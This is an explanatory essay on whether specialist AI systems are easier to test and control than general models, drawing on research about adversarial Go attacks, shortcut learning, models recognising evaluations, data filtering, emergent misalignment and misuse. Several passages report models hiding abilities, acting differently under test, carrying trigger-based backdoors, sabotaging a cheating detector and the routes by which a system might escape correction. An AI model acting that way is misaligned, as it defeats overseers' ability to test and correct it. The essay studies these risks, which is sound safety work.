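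The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding KataGo's stones. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to its ring of stones until it is too late to save them. People can learn the method too: Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

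KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own, and trained a new attacker against each:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker, percent |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91 |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81 |
| A different type of network | 78 |

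The defences worked better against the old attacks than against new ones. Closing one gap did not show that the others were closed.

The calculation of 3/*p* explains why ordinary testing missed the weakness. It assumes trials drawn at random from normal play, where opponents almost never build such a ring. That assumption fails when someone deliberately looks for the worst case, because a weakness that comes up once in ten million ordinary games can come up in every game against an opponent who knows about it.

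Drexler is right that operators can test a fixed system and expect copies to behave the same way. This also helps attackers, who can practise on one copy and use what they learn against all the others. Whether this matters depends on the domain. Fraudsters will look for payments that a fraud detector lets through, but the weather doesn't try to mislead a forecasting model. A proof covering every input would remove the problem, but nobody has proved that KataGo will never miss such an attack.

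### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Test results can be a poor guide to later performance even in medical imaging, where a system faces no opponent. In a 2018 study in *PLOS Medicine*, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. They measured performance with the *AUC*, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1.

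A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. In the training data, 34 percent of patients from Mount Sinai in New York had pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Another network correctly identified which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

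A program that went only by which hospital an X-ray came from would have scored about 0.86 on the joint test, so most of the network's apparent skill could have come from recognising the source. Nobody designed it to do this, but training reinforces whatever lowers the error, and the hospital was a very good clue to the right answer in that collection of X-rays.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, describes the same kind of fault in networks that detected COVID-19. The networks relied partly on printed markings and the patient's position, and did much worse on images from other hospitals.

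All these systems were narrow in their inputs, outputs, data and objective. This kept them from learning about unrelated subjects, but they could still learn to rely on irrelevant details within their domain, such as X-ray markers. Restricting the data may even make such faults more likely, since a network that has seen images from only a few hospitals has less chance to learn that the markers are irrelevant.

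However, the fault is easier to find in a narrow system. A hospital can collect a few hundred of its own X-rays with known diagnoses and measure how well the network does on them before relying on it. It has to repeat the check when it buys a new scanner, just as ECMWF had to retrain its weather model when the data it started from changed. Someone who buys a general model would have to run such checks for every task their staff might use it for.

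### Carrying safe behaviour over to new tasks

One way to reduce testing is to check that a system behaves safely on some tasks and assume that it will do so on similar ones. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that carrying out a new task safely can be inherently harder to learn than just carrying it out, which is a reason to distrust that assumption.

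Suppose, for example, that a flying robot has two possible destinations a metre apart on the far side of a wall. If it ignores the wall, it flies in almost the same direction to either, but if it avoids the wall, it may have to go round the left end for one and the right end for the other. A tiny change in the task can therefore completely change the safe route. A network that has practised with only one of the destinations can easily guess the direct route to the other, but not the safe one.

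Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for one of the simplest kinds of control problem. The system's state at each step depends on its last state, the controller's command and an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind. A task, *Q*, specifies how heavily each deviation from the target counts. For each task there is a best controller if nobody worries about the worst disturbances, *K*ᵤ(*Q*), and another that does as well as possible against the worst ones, *K*ₛ(*Q*). They compare how sharply the two respond when the task changes. The measure is the *Lipschitz constant*, written Lip, which is the largest possible change in the controller divided by the change in the task. Under certain conditions,

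Lip(*K*ₛ) ≥ α³ / (‖*A*‖ · (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)) · Lip(*K*ᵤ).

‖*A*‖ measures how much of a deviation remains after one step if the controller does nothing. ‖*B*‖ measures how strongly the controller's commands affect the system, and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ is large when some commands are only lightly penalized. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the three are aligned.

Suppose α and ‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖ are both 1. If one percent of a deviation remains after each step, the safe controller is at least 1/(0.01 × 6), or about 17, times as sensitive to the task. If 20 percent remains, the formula gives only 0.83, which is too low to show that the safe controller is more sensitive. The guarantee is therefore strongest for systems that mostly settle down by themselves. In Slutzky and colleagues' simulations, the safe controller was always more sensitive, including where the theorem doesn't apply.

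The study also trained networks to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it, then measured how far each network's actions differed from its teacher's. These errors have different scales in different settings, so they can only be meaningfully compared within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control problem | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
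| | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Language model handling customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The two kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on practised tasks, but on new tasks the safe teacher was much harder in the first two settings and moderately harder in the third. The language model in the third setting had only about a billion parameters, so a large model might do better.

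Slutzky and colleagues set out other limits of the theorem. It covers withstanding disturbances but not avoiding forbidden areas. It uses sensitivity as a stand-in for how hard something is to learn, a link that other research supports but the theorem doesn't prove. Both the theory and the experiments concern systems that learn by imitation, so a system that practises and is penalised for accidents might generalise differently.

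The result mostly supports the view that systems with a fixed task are easier to assess. The plasma controllers described earlier each hold one target shape, so testers can check safety on the task that the controller will perform. But the quadcopter is also a specialist, and its safe behaviour carried over badly from one destination to another. Assessors of a system that accepts new tasks should test its safety on many of them, even when all the tasks belong to one domain and the system can clearly perform them.

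### Predicting where a general model will succeed

The estimate of 30 million trials assumes a thousand tasks with nothing in common. If success at some tasks predicts success at others, testers can assess a generalist with far fewer trials.

Zhou, Casares and their co-authors want developers to aim for this kind of predictability. They imagine six driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, while another's failures follow no obvious pattern. Only the first is useful, because its owner can keep it to straight roads. The owner is in effect setting an operational design domain after training, based on where the system works. People could do the same with a general model if they could predict which requests it would handle well.

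*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to make such predictions for language models. One language model rates how much each test question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning or knowledge of a subject. The tested model's results on these questions give a profile of its abilities. If it usually fails questions that need a high level of reasoning, it will probably fail a new question with the same rating, even in a subject nobody has tested.

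The researchers applied this to 15 models and 63 tasks. The ratings gave better predictions than other methods, including a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions. The advantage was largest for new tasks and new sets of questions, where testers most need help. In a supplement to the version later published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that they measure abilities because a fixed set of tests can represent the work of a model built for one task, but not everything people do with a general one.

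These methods could considerably reduce the amount of testing a broad model needs. Suppose a predictor picks out requests on which a model should fail less than once in 10,000 times. Testers can check that claim with about 30,000 such requests drawn from all thousand tasks together, instead of 30,000 from each. But they would have to trust that the predictor is equally reliable for every task, which separate tests would have checked. A predictor that is accurate on average may also be unable to recognise such rare failures.

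The study also measured only ability, which doesn't show whether a model will answer honestly or refuse a dangerous request. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding scales for safety, but if Slutzky and colleagues are right, safe behaviour may be harder to predict from one task to the next than ability is.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A general model may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

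A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, though it won't necessarily do so. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide its abilities or aims.

The 3/*p* calculation gives too few trials for a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the system recognises nine tests in ten, at most one trial in ten gives any information about how it behaves in use, so the number of trials needed rises from 30,000 to at least 300,000. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials is enough.

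The clearest advantage of a specialist with narrow inputs is that testers can give it the same inputs it would get in real use, so it can't behave differently in a test. AlphaZero's chess player, for example, receives only a position and a few facts about the game, which are the same in a test as in a real match. For a weather model or a plasma controller, testers can replay measurements recorded in real use.

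Being narrow doesn't necessarily make a system easier to assess. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed the engine software in its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software kept pollution low during a test and let it rise on the road. It was highly specialised, but its inputs still differed between the laboratory and the road. Researchers had noticed the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads.

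Testers can try the same approach with a general model by copying real use as closely as possible. This is harder than setting up a board for a chess system, because a model that reads email, browses the web and runs programs receives many more details. Testers would have to get all of them right to make the test convincing.

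## Whether specialists are easier to control

When a test shows that a system is doing something its operators don't want, they still have to correct it or switch it off, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to stop them. Many people think a specialist poses little danger of this kind, however good it is at its job.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, rates AI systems on three properties:

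- *Autonomy* is the ability to act without somebody directing each step.
- *Generality* is breadth of scope, including the ability to adapt to new tasks.
- *Intelligence* is competence at the tasks the system does.

Aguirre argues that systems that rate very highly on all three pose the most acute risks, and that a system lacking any one is easier to manage. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, adopted the scheme, and its 2026 edition kept it. The table combines examples from Aguirre and the conference.

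| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| Car that drives better than any person | High | Low | High |
| Highly capable general system that can't act independently | Low | High | High |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | High | High | Low |
| Full artificial general intelligence | High | High | High |

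The *Singapore Consensus* describes AlphaFold and the lawn mower as easy to control. It says even the car, which doesn't exist yet, would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because its generality is low.

Aguirre wants the law to follow the scheme. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could show they had been careless. Makers of self-driving cars would face their current regulations, without the extra liability. Aguirre makes an exception for some systems that people could misuse, and would probably put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

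All three properties come in degrees. The web chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* from Keep the Future Human lists AlphaFold as narrow but MuZero as general-purpose. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi, Go and a set of video games. Its operators can switch it off as easily as any chess program, so a system can count as general on such a list without being hard to control.

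Neither Aguirre nor the *Singapore Consensus* offers an experiment to support the claim about the car, so the claim depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose the car's engineers want to change its software. To stop them, the car would have to learn of their plan, work out how to prevent it, and then act, perhaps by copying itself to another computer or persuading an employee to help. None of these is a driving skill, so however much its developers improved its driving, the car would be no closer to resisting them. But the training that makes a generalist a better programmer or negotiator also makes it better at the things it would need to do to escape correction.

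This argument is strong, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that the car has very little information about the people who oversee it. The second is that the car lacks abilities outside driving, rather than having them and not using them. The third is that training the car to drive affects only how it drives.

### Whether a specialist has a model of its overseers

AlphaZero's chess player meets the first assumption, since its inputs never include an operator. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described *STEM AI*, a design that would give far more capable systems some of the same protection. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't considering anything else. Without detailed knowledge of people, the model would be much less able to trick them. It could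 still be very valuable, because problems such as protein folding don't require that knowledge.

Hubinger didn't expect this training to give a model good aims, and thought that the most capable models of this kind would probably come into conflict with people. The hope was that confining a model to its problems would prevent such conflict. But even a model that considers only engineering problems might design a second system that considers much more. STEM AI also couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It might produce powerful new technology, including better tools for building AI, without improving our understanding of how to control what people build with them.

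Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had made a more general case in 2019, in *Thoughts on Human Models*. By a human model they mean anything in a system that represents how people think or what they prefer or approve of. Their main argument is that human models can make a system's work harder to check. Suppose a city asks a very capable AI to design its public transport. The planners can't try out every design, so they accept those that look good on review. A system that models only transport will sometimes make mistakes, but it can't tailor them to the planners' blind spots. A system that also models what planners approve of may produce designs that look better than they are.

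Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Say each system produces a good plan half the time, and the planners accept every good plan. The system without a human model makes ordinary mistakes, and the planners catch 90 percent of its bad plans. The other system's bad plans suit the planners' taste, and they catch only 10 percent. The chance that an accepted plan is good is then

without a human model: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91 percent
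with a human model: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53 percent.

The systems are equally good at transport, but the second system's human model makes the review almost worthless. Avoiding human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the planners reject a plan, revise the system and try again, they will gradually select for a system whose plans get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can consider what the planners will approve every time it makes a plan.

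They also worry about bugs. If a programming error reverses a puzzle solver's objective, the system avoids solving puzzles. The same error in a system built to satisfy human preferences could make it seek out whatever people most dislike.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard these arguments as decisive, and they raise several difficulties. To be useful, a system needs information about what people want, which is also information about people. Like Arbital's contributors, they find it unclear how a theorem prover would lead to a better future. The data may also reveal the people who produced them, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

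That last difficulty is serious for STEM AI. Problems in physics textbooks usually have a solution, often a neat one, and rarely include facts the student doesn't need. A model that learned these patterns would score better, but it would have learned something about teachers as well as physics. Scientific papers reveal much more. Scientists try to persuade reviewers, cite colleagues and admit some weaknesses more readily than others, so a network that predicts their papers well will learn a good deal about how they think. Unless the developers leave out psychology, computer security and AI research, the training data will also cover how people deceive one another and how researchers test and monitor systems like the model itself.

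How much a system learns about people therefore depends more on the form of its data than on the subject. Plasma physicists describe their aims and mistakes in their papers, but a magnetic sensor reading from a tokamak contains almost nothing about the physicist who installed the sensor. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly expect a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people.

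The self-driving car is an awkward case because it can't drive safely without predicting what people will do. But predicting where a cyclist will be in three seconds hardly helps it predict whether an engineer will approve next month's software update. The claim about the car therefore requires only that it know nothing useful about the people who can correct it and that it can't take any action that affects them.

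Developers can accidentally undermine this. Suppose a car asks a remote operator for help when it is stuck, and training penalises it for every request. Like the cooling system that chills the lobby, it may learn to avoid its overseers, by forcing its way through situations where it should ask for help. If somebody noticed the problem, the company could correct it by retraining the car, which has no way to prevent that.

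### Whether the missing abilities are really absent

A system may fail a test of some ability because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability but doesn't show it. The difference matters a lot for control. Operators who believe that a system can't write computer viruses won't guard against viruses, and will be unprepared if a new instruction or a little further training brings the ability out.

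The most reliable way to keep an ability out of an AI system is to make the system small and build it for one task. The networks that give collision advice to aircraft have 300 units and five inputs. They have never been given text and have no room to store a language, so nobody needs to check them for a hidden ability to write. The beam-analysis model Mini-Enedina shows that developers can take this approach with a small language model too. But a small network trained on so little can't discuss a patient's history or summarise a contract.

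For tasks like those, developers need a larger model trained on a wide range of text. They can filter certain subjects out of its training data, or train it on everything and remove the unwanted abilities afterwards, which researchers call *unlearning*. A modest amount of further training can often bring the removed abilities back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Deep Ignorance*. They tried to keep a language model from learning facts related to biological weapons, and tested it with a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless topics.

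Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every training document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that another language model had generated, and passed about nine in ten documents without further checks. Because many harmless texts also mention pathogens, a small neural network then classified each remaining document by whether it was about the forbidden subject. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8 percent of the main collection.

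O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion *tokens* of text (a token is a word or part of a word), varying whether and how strictly they filtered the data. People can do well on the original test without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

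On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. Circuit breakers, a method for removing knowledge later, suppressed the knowledge slightly better on those questions. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

The methods differed in how well they withstood attempts to restore the knowledge. The researchers trained each model further on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, in 10,000 steps that took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a more than tenfold improvement over methods that remove knowledge later. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but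 it quickly undid the circuit breakers. A company that fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers on its own harmless documents might therefore restore the removed knowledge by accident.

This resistance has limits. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run several thousand more. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. The test they used and its roughly 24,000 documents are part of a set of materials that cost over $200,000 to make.

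The experiment also showed that filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers made this harder, so filtering and circuit breakers work better together, but no combination withstood further training followed by questions with the passage supplied. A filtered model with access to a search engine may therefore be able to look up much of what it lacks. A company that controls what its model can look up could use this ability to open a database of sensitive research to trusted users and keep it closed to everybody else.

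O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had another language model rewrite the forbidden documents with errors, then added the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit, and often raised the models' scores on the test. Perhaps the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

Although these results come from fairly small models that developers hadn't trained to hold a conversation, they are still good evidence that developers can leave out a body of specific facts. But the filter removed only one subject, while a strict medical specialist would have to leave out nearly everything except medicine. Knowledge of people would be especially hard to filter out, because it appears throughout novels, court judgments, emails and patients' notes.

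#### Skills that follow from other skills

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows another limit. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and describes it as its most capable open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anybody can download (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). A developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, so Moonshot tried to reduce the model's hacking ability before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

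The removal about doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But it reduced the improvement over the old model by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

The timing of the filtering may be part of the explanation. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model keeps the old one's base and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could filter only the data it added, and the new model would retain whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Maier also notes that the later training included much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

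Finding a way to break into a program takes many of the same skills as finding out why it crashes. Both involve reading the code, working out what happens with unusual input, trying it and learning from the result. A model that practises these skills on ordinary programming will get better at hacking even if it never sees an attack. But general reasoning won't supply specific facts, such as which mutations appeared in a laboratory experiment the model has never read about.

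Filtering also seems to do little to prevent tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but fails for tendencies that don't require such knowledge. Resisting an operator may be closer to a tendency than to a fact, so a developer can't rely on filtering to rule it out.

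Anyone who says that a specialist lacks some ability should explain how they know. For a network that takes five numbers as input, the design is enough evidence. For a filtered language model, the explanation depends on the kind of ability, and testers should check it by trying to restore the ability through further training. It would be a mistake to expect a programming specialist to lack hacking ability.

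### Whether narrow training has narrow effects

Most specialist language models start as general models and are then trained further for one job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that this training can greatly change how a model behaves outside that job, although developers usually expect the rest of its behaviour to stay much the same.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each one, a user asks for code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concern morality, politics or AI. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code. But when the researchers asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave users dangerous advice. On eight questions the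 researchers had chosen, about 20 percent of its answers were like this. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Comparisons with other training data helped to identify the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in a computer security class. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. It also mattered that the assistant in the training data was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

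In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular marker. The resulting model misbehaved only when the marker was present, including on subjects other than programming. A tester who didn't know about the marker would almost certainly have missed the problem.

Later experiments used data closer to what a specialist's developers might have. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions became harmful. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, so choosing a smaller language model is not enough to avoid it.

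Researchers have since found a plausible explanation. General models learn from text by all kinds of people, and can continue a page by a careful doctor as easily as one by a swindler. When fine-tuning rewards bad medical advice, the network could learn a rule that applies only to medicine, or it could shift towards writing like somebody who gives bad advice in general. The general change is simpler because the network doesn't have to detect the subject. Turner, Soligo and their colleagues later trained a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model learned the general change.

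In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this shift inside the network. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strong when the model processed text by morally dubious characters, and narrow training on bad data had increased it. Models gave more harmful answers when the researchers strengthened the pattern and fewer when they weakened it. The researchers could also repair a damaged model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred good examples.

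Most of these experiments measured what models said, which is weak evidence about whether operators could control them. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where such cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in other ways at about the same time. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of attempts.

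When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This fits Betley and colleagues' result with the security class. What a model learns from an act seems to depend partly on whether the act betrays someone.

#### Why the starting point matters

A specialist made from a general model is exposed to this problem because it inherits everything the general model learned. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records to answer questions about medicines. If many of the records contain careless advice, the model may become careless or malicious in other areas too, including in how it treats its operators' instructions. The hospital would probably test the model only on medicines, so it would find at most that some of the answers were poor.

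A plasma controller trained from random parameters can't go wrong in this way, because it has never learned about swindlers, rebellious robots or anything else that a bad reward could bring out. If its developers reward the wrong plasma shape, it will produce that shape, which could damage the machine. Developers of such systems can concentrate on faults in the domain, such as the Go program KataGo's blind spot for encircled stones.

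Systems trained from scratch on text from one field fall somewhere between these cases. Court judgments describe thousands of frauds, so a network trained only on them could learn how a fraudster writes. It might then shift towards that character if somebody fine-tuned it on dishonest contracts. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the explanation above suggests that the shift depends on whether the training data include people who behave badly, rather than on how many subjects the data cover.

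In these experiments, bad data caused the harmful effects, and ordinary good data didn't. Good data can still have milder side effects, as with the medical model that came to call ordinary words jargon. Developers of language specialists therefore have reason to check the quality of their fine-tuning data and to test the finished model well outside its domain. Specialists were attractive because they seemed to need less testing, and this wider testing removes part of that advantage.

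The same reasoning applies to the superhuman car. If its developers train a driving network from scratch on camera images and steering commands, the argument for its safety is strong. If they start from a general model because it can already interpret road signs, the car's software may be nearly as general as a chatbot, even though its job is still narrow.

### Limiting access and knowledge

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes a different way to think about what makes a system dangerous. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, describes a system's effect on the world as the sum of three terms:

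*IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

*I* is intelligence, which Luuk defines as skill at choosing ideas that turn out to be right when tested. *K* is the relevant knowledge the system can access. *C* is the system's own control over the world, meaning the actions it has the permission and means to carry out. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term covers what a system achieves by making discoveries, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what it can do through access alone. For example, someone with the authority to close a power station can have a large effect without being clever or well informed.

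Suppose a general agent has *I* = 0.9, *K* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.5. Its total is 0.36 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.26. Its operators could halve any one of the three:

| Change | Total | Reduction, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Halve intelligence | 1.08 | 14 |
| Halve knowledge | 0.88 | 30 |
| Halve control over the world | 0.63 | 50 |

Luuk's conclusion that restricting access and knowledge does more for safety than restricting intelligence follows from the structure of the formula, in which *C* appears in all three terms, *K* in two and *I* in only one. Luuk presents the formula as a simple scheme that meets some reasonable conditions. The conditions are reasonable, since a system that can't act or communicate has almost no effect, whatever it knows, but they don't show that the terms should have equal weight or that the three quantities are independent.

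Luuk also ran a simulation, which provides a separate argument. An agent looks for improvements by testing ideas one at a time, and some discoveries make others possible. With probability *β* it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are any good, its chance of picking a good one is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If one idea in ten is good, a clever agent with *β* = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of picking a good one, and an ordinary agent with *β* = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the clever agent makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. If one in a hundred is good, it is about 8.3 times as fast. The advantage never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine times, however rare good ideas become. Each test takes the same time for both agents, so even a perfect chooser has to wait for the results. In one physical setting, where a test took a hundred times as long as in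 a comparable digital one, the perfect chooser needed about 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

Luuk then added steps for which the agent needed permission. In the digital setting, the clever agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. For example, if an ordinary agent needs 90 days and a clever one needs 10, the clever one is nine times as fast. If both also have to wait 20 days for approval, they need 110 and 30 days, and the advantage falls to less than four times. The clever agent wastes little time on failed ideas, so approval takes up a much larger share of its total.

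The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test or find a cheaper one, which real scientists often do. It also assumes that an agent can't get round the approval steps. Luuk counts breaking into another computer as an increase in the agent's control over the world, so restricting that control partly means building restrictions the agent can't break. Whether it can break them may depend on how intelligent it is. Luuk accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure, and that the argument is weakest where everything happens inside computers. The paper recommends designs that "put physics in the loop", so that important steps have to wait for something in the physical world.

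Despite these problems, Luuk's distinction helps explain which specialists are easy to control. The plasma controller at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego may be better at its job than any person, but it knows almost nothing else and can only send commands to that machine's 18 coils. Its lack of knowledge and access protects its operators, and making it better at shaping plasma wouldn't change that. Under Aguirre's scheme, the controller is also easy to control, because it has little generality, which usually goes together with broad knowledge and many possible actions.

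The two approaches differ on narrow systems with great power. Imagine a program that balances supply and demand on a national electricity grid and can disconnect a city within a second. Its low generality makes it easier to manage under Aguirre's scheme, but its access alone makes it dangerous under Luuk's. The program wouldn't resist being switched off, so in that sense its operators couldn't lose control of it, but they might not be able to stop it before it cut the power to a hospital. The operators should limit how much it can disconnect at once, which protects people even if nobody reacts in time.

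Operators can place similar limits on a general model by withholding network access, choosing which documents it may read and requiring a person's approval for certain actions. This gives them some of the benefits of a specialist without building one. The limits have to be stronger, though, because a general model may understand what they are for and know how people have bypassed similar ones. Filtering its training data can remove some of that knowledge, but probably not the programming skill it would need to find a new way to bypass them.

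## Harm that a specialist can do inside its domain

A program that balances an electricity grid wouldn't resist its operators, but it could still cut power to a hospital. Restricting a system to one domain mainly protects against loss of control, in which the system pursues goals its operators didn't choose and can't correct. It does much less to prevent accidents or misuse, in which someone uses a working system to cause harm.

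### Why breadth and danger are separate

Restricting a system to one domain can keep it from having the abilities it would need to resist correction, but people can still misuse the ability its developers meant it to have. The system doesn't need to plan or have bad intentions, because the person misusing it can supply both.

Accidents don't require breadth either. Suppose a program recommends doses for a million prescriptions a year, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and one wrong dose in ten does serious harm. The expected number of people it seriously harms each year is

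1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 10.

If the program also learned to write poetry, the answer would still be 10. But breadth can affect the result indirectly. A narrow program may be easier to test, which could lower its error rate, but doctors who trust it for that reason may also use it more.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who intends to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of people, the AI itself, or nobody. Only one of the five routes requires an AI that intends to kill, though that doesn't make the other four more likely. Some of the paper's stories still depend on very general machines, such as the one where nobody intends to kill, but robots take over the economy and people gradually starve. In another story, however, a robotics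 company releases deadly pathogens after a government attacks a different robotics company, and the knowledge needed to make the pathogens belongs to a single field.

### Toxic molecules

Drug designers use AI to propose new molecules and normally want it to avoid toxic ones. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported reversing this objective in their own model. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

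Nobody made any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment therefore shows how easily people can redirect such a model, but does not show how poisonous the molecules it proposes are. Someone with a long list of predicted poisons would still have to make one.

The model was already restricted to designing molecules, so making it narrower wouldn't have helped. It could propose poisons because its developers had taught it to recognise them, an ability it needed to design safe drugs.

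### Genome models

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a sequence of DNA, much as a language model does with text. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), it trained on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes. It can predict which mutations are likely to cause disease, and it can design new sequences. Its makers released the whole model for anybody to download. They left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data to reduce the risk of misuse.

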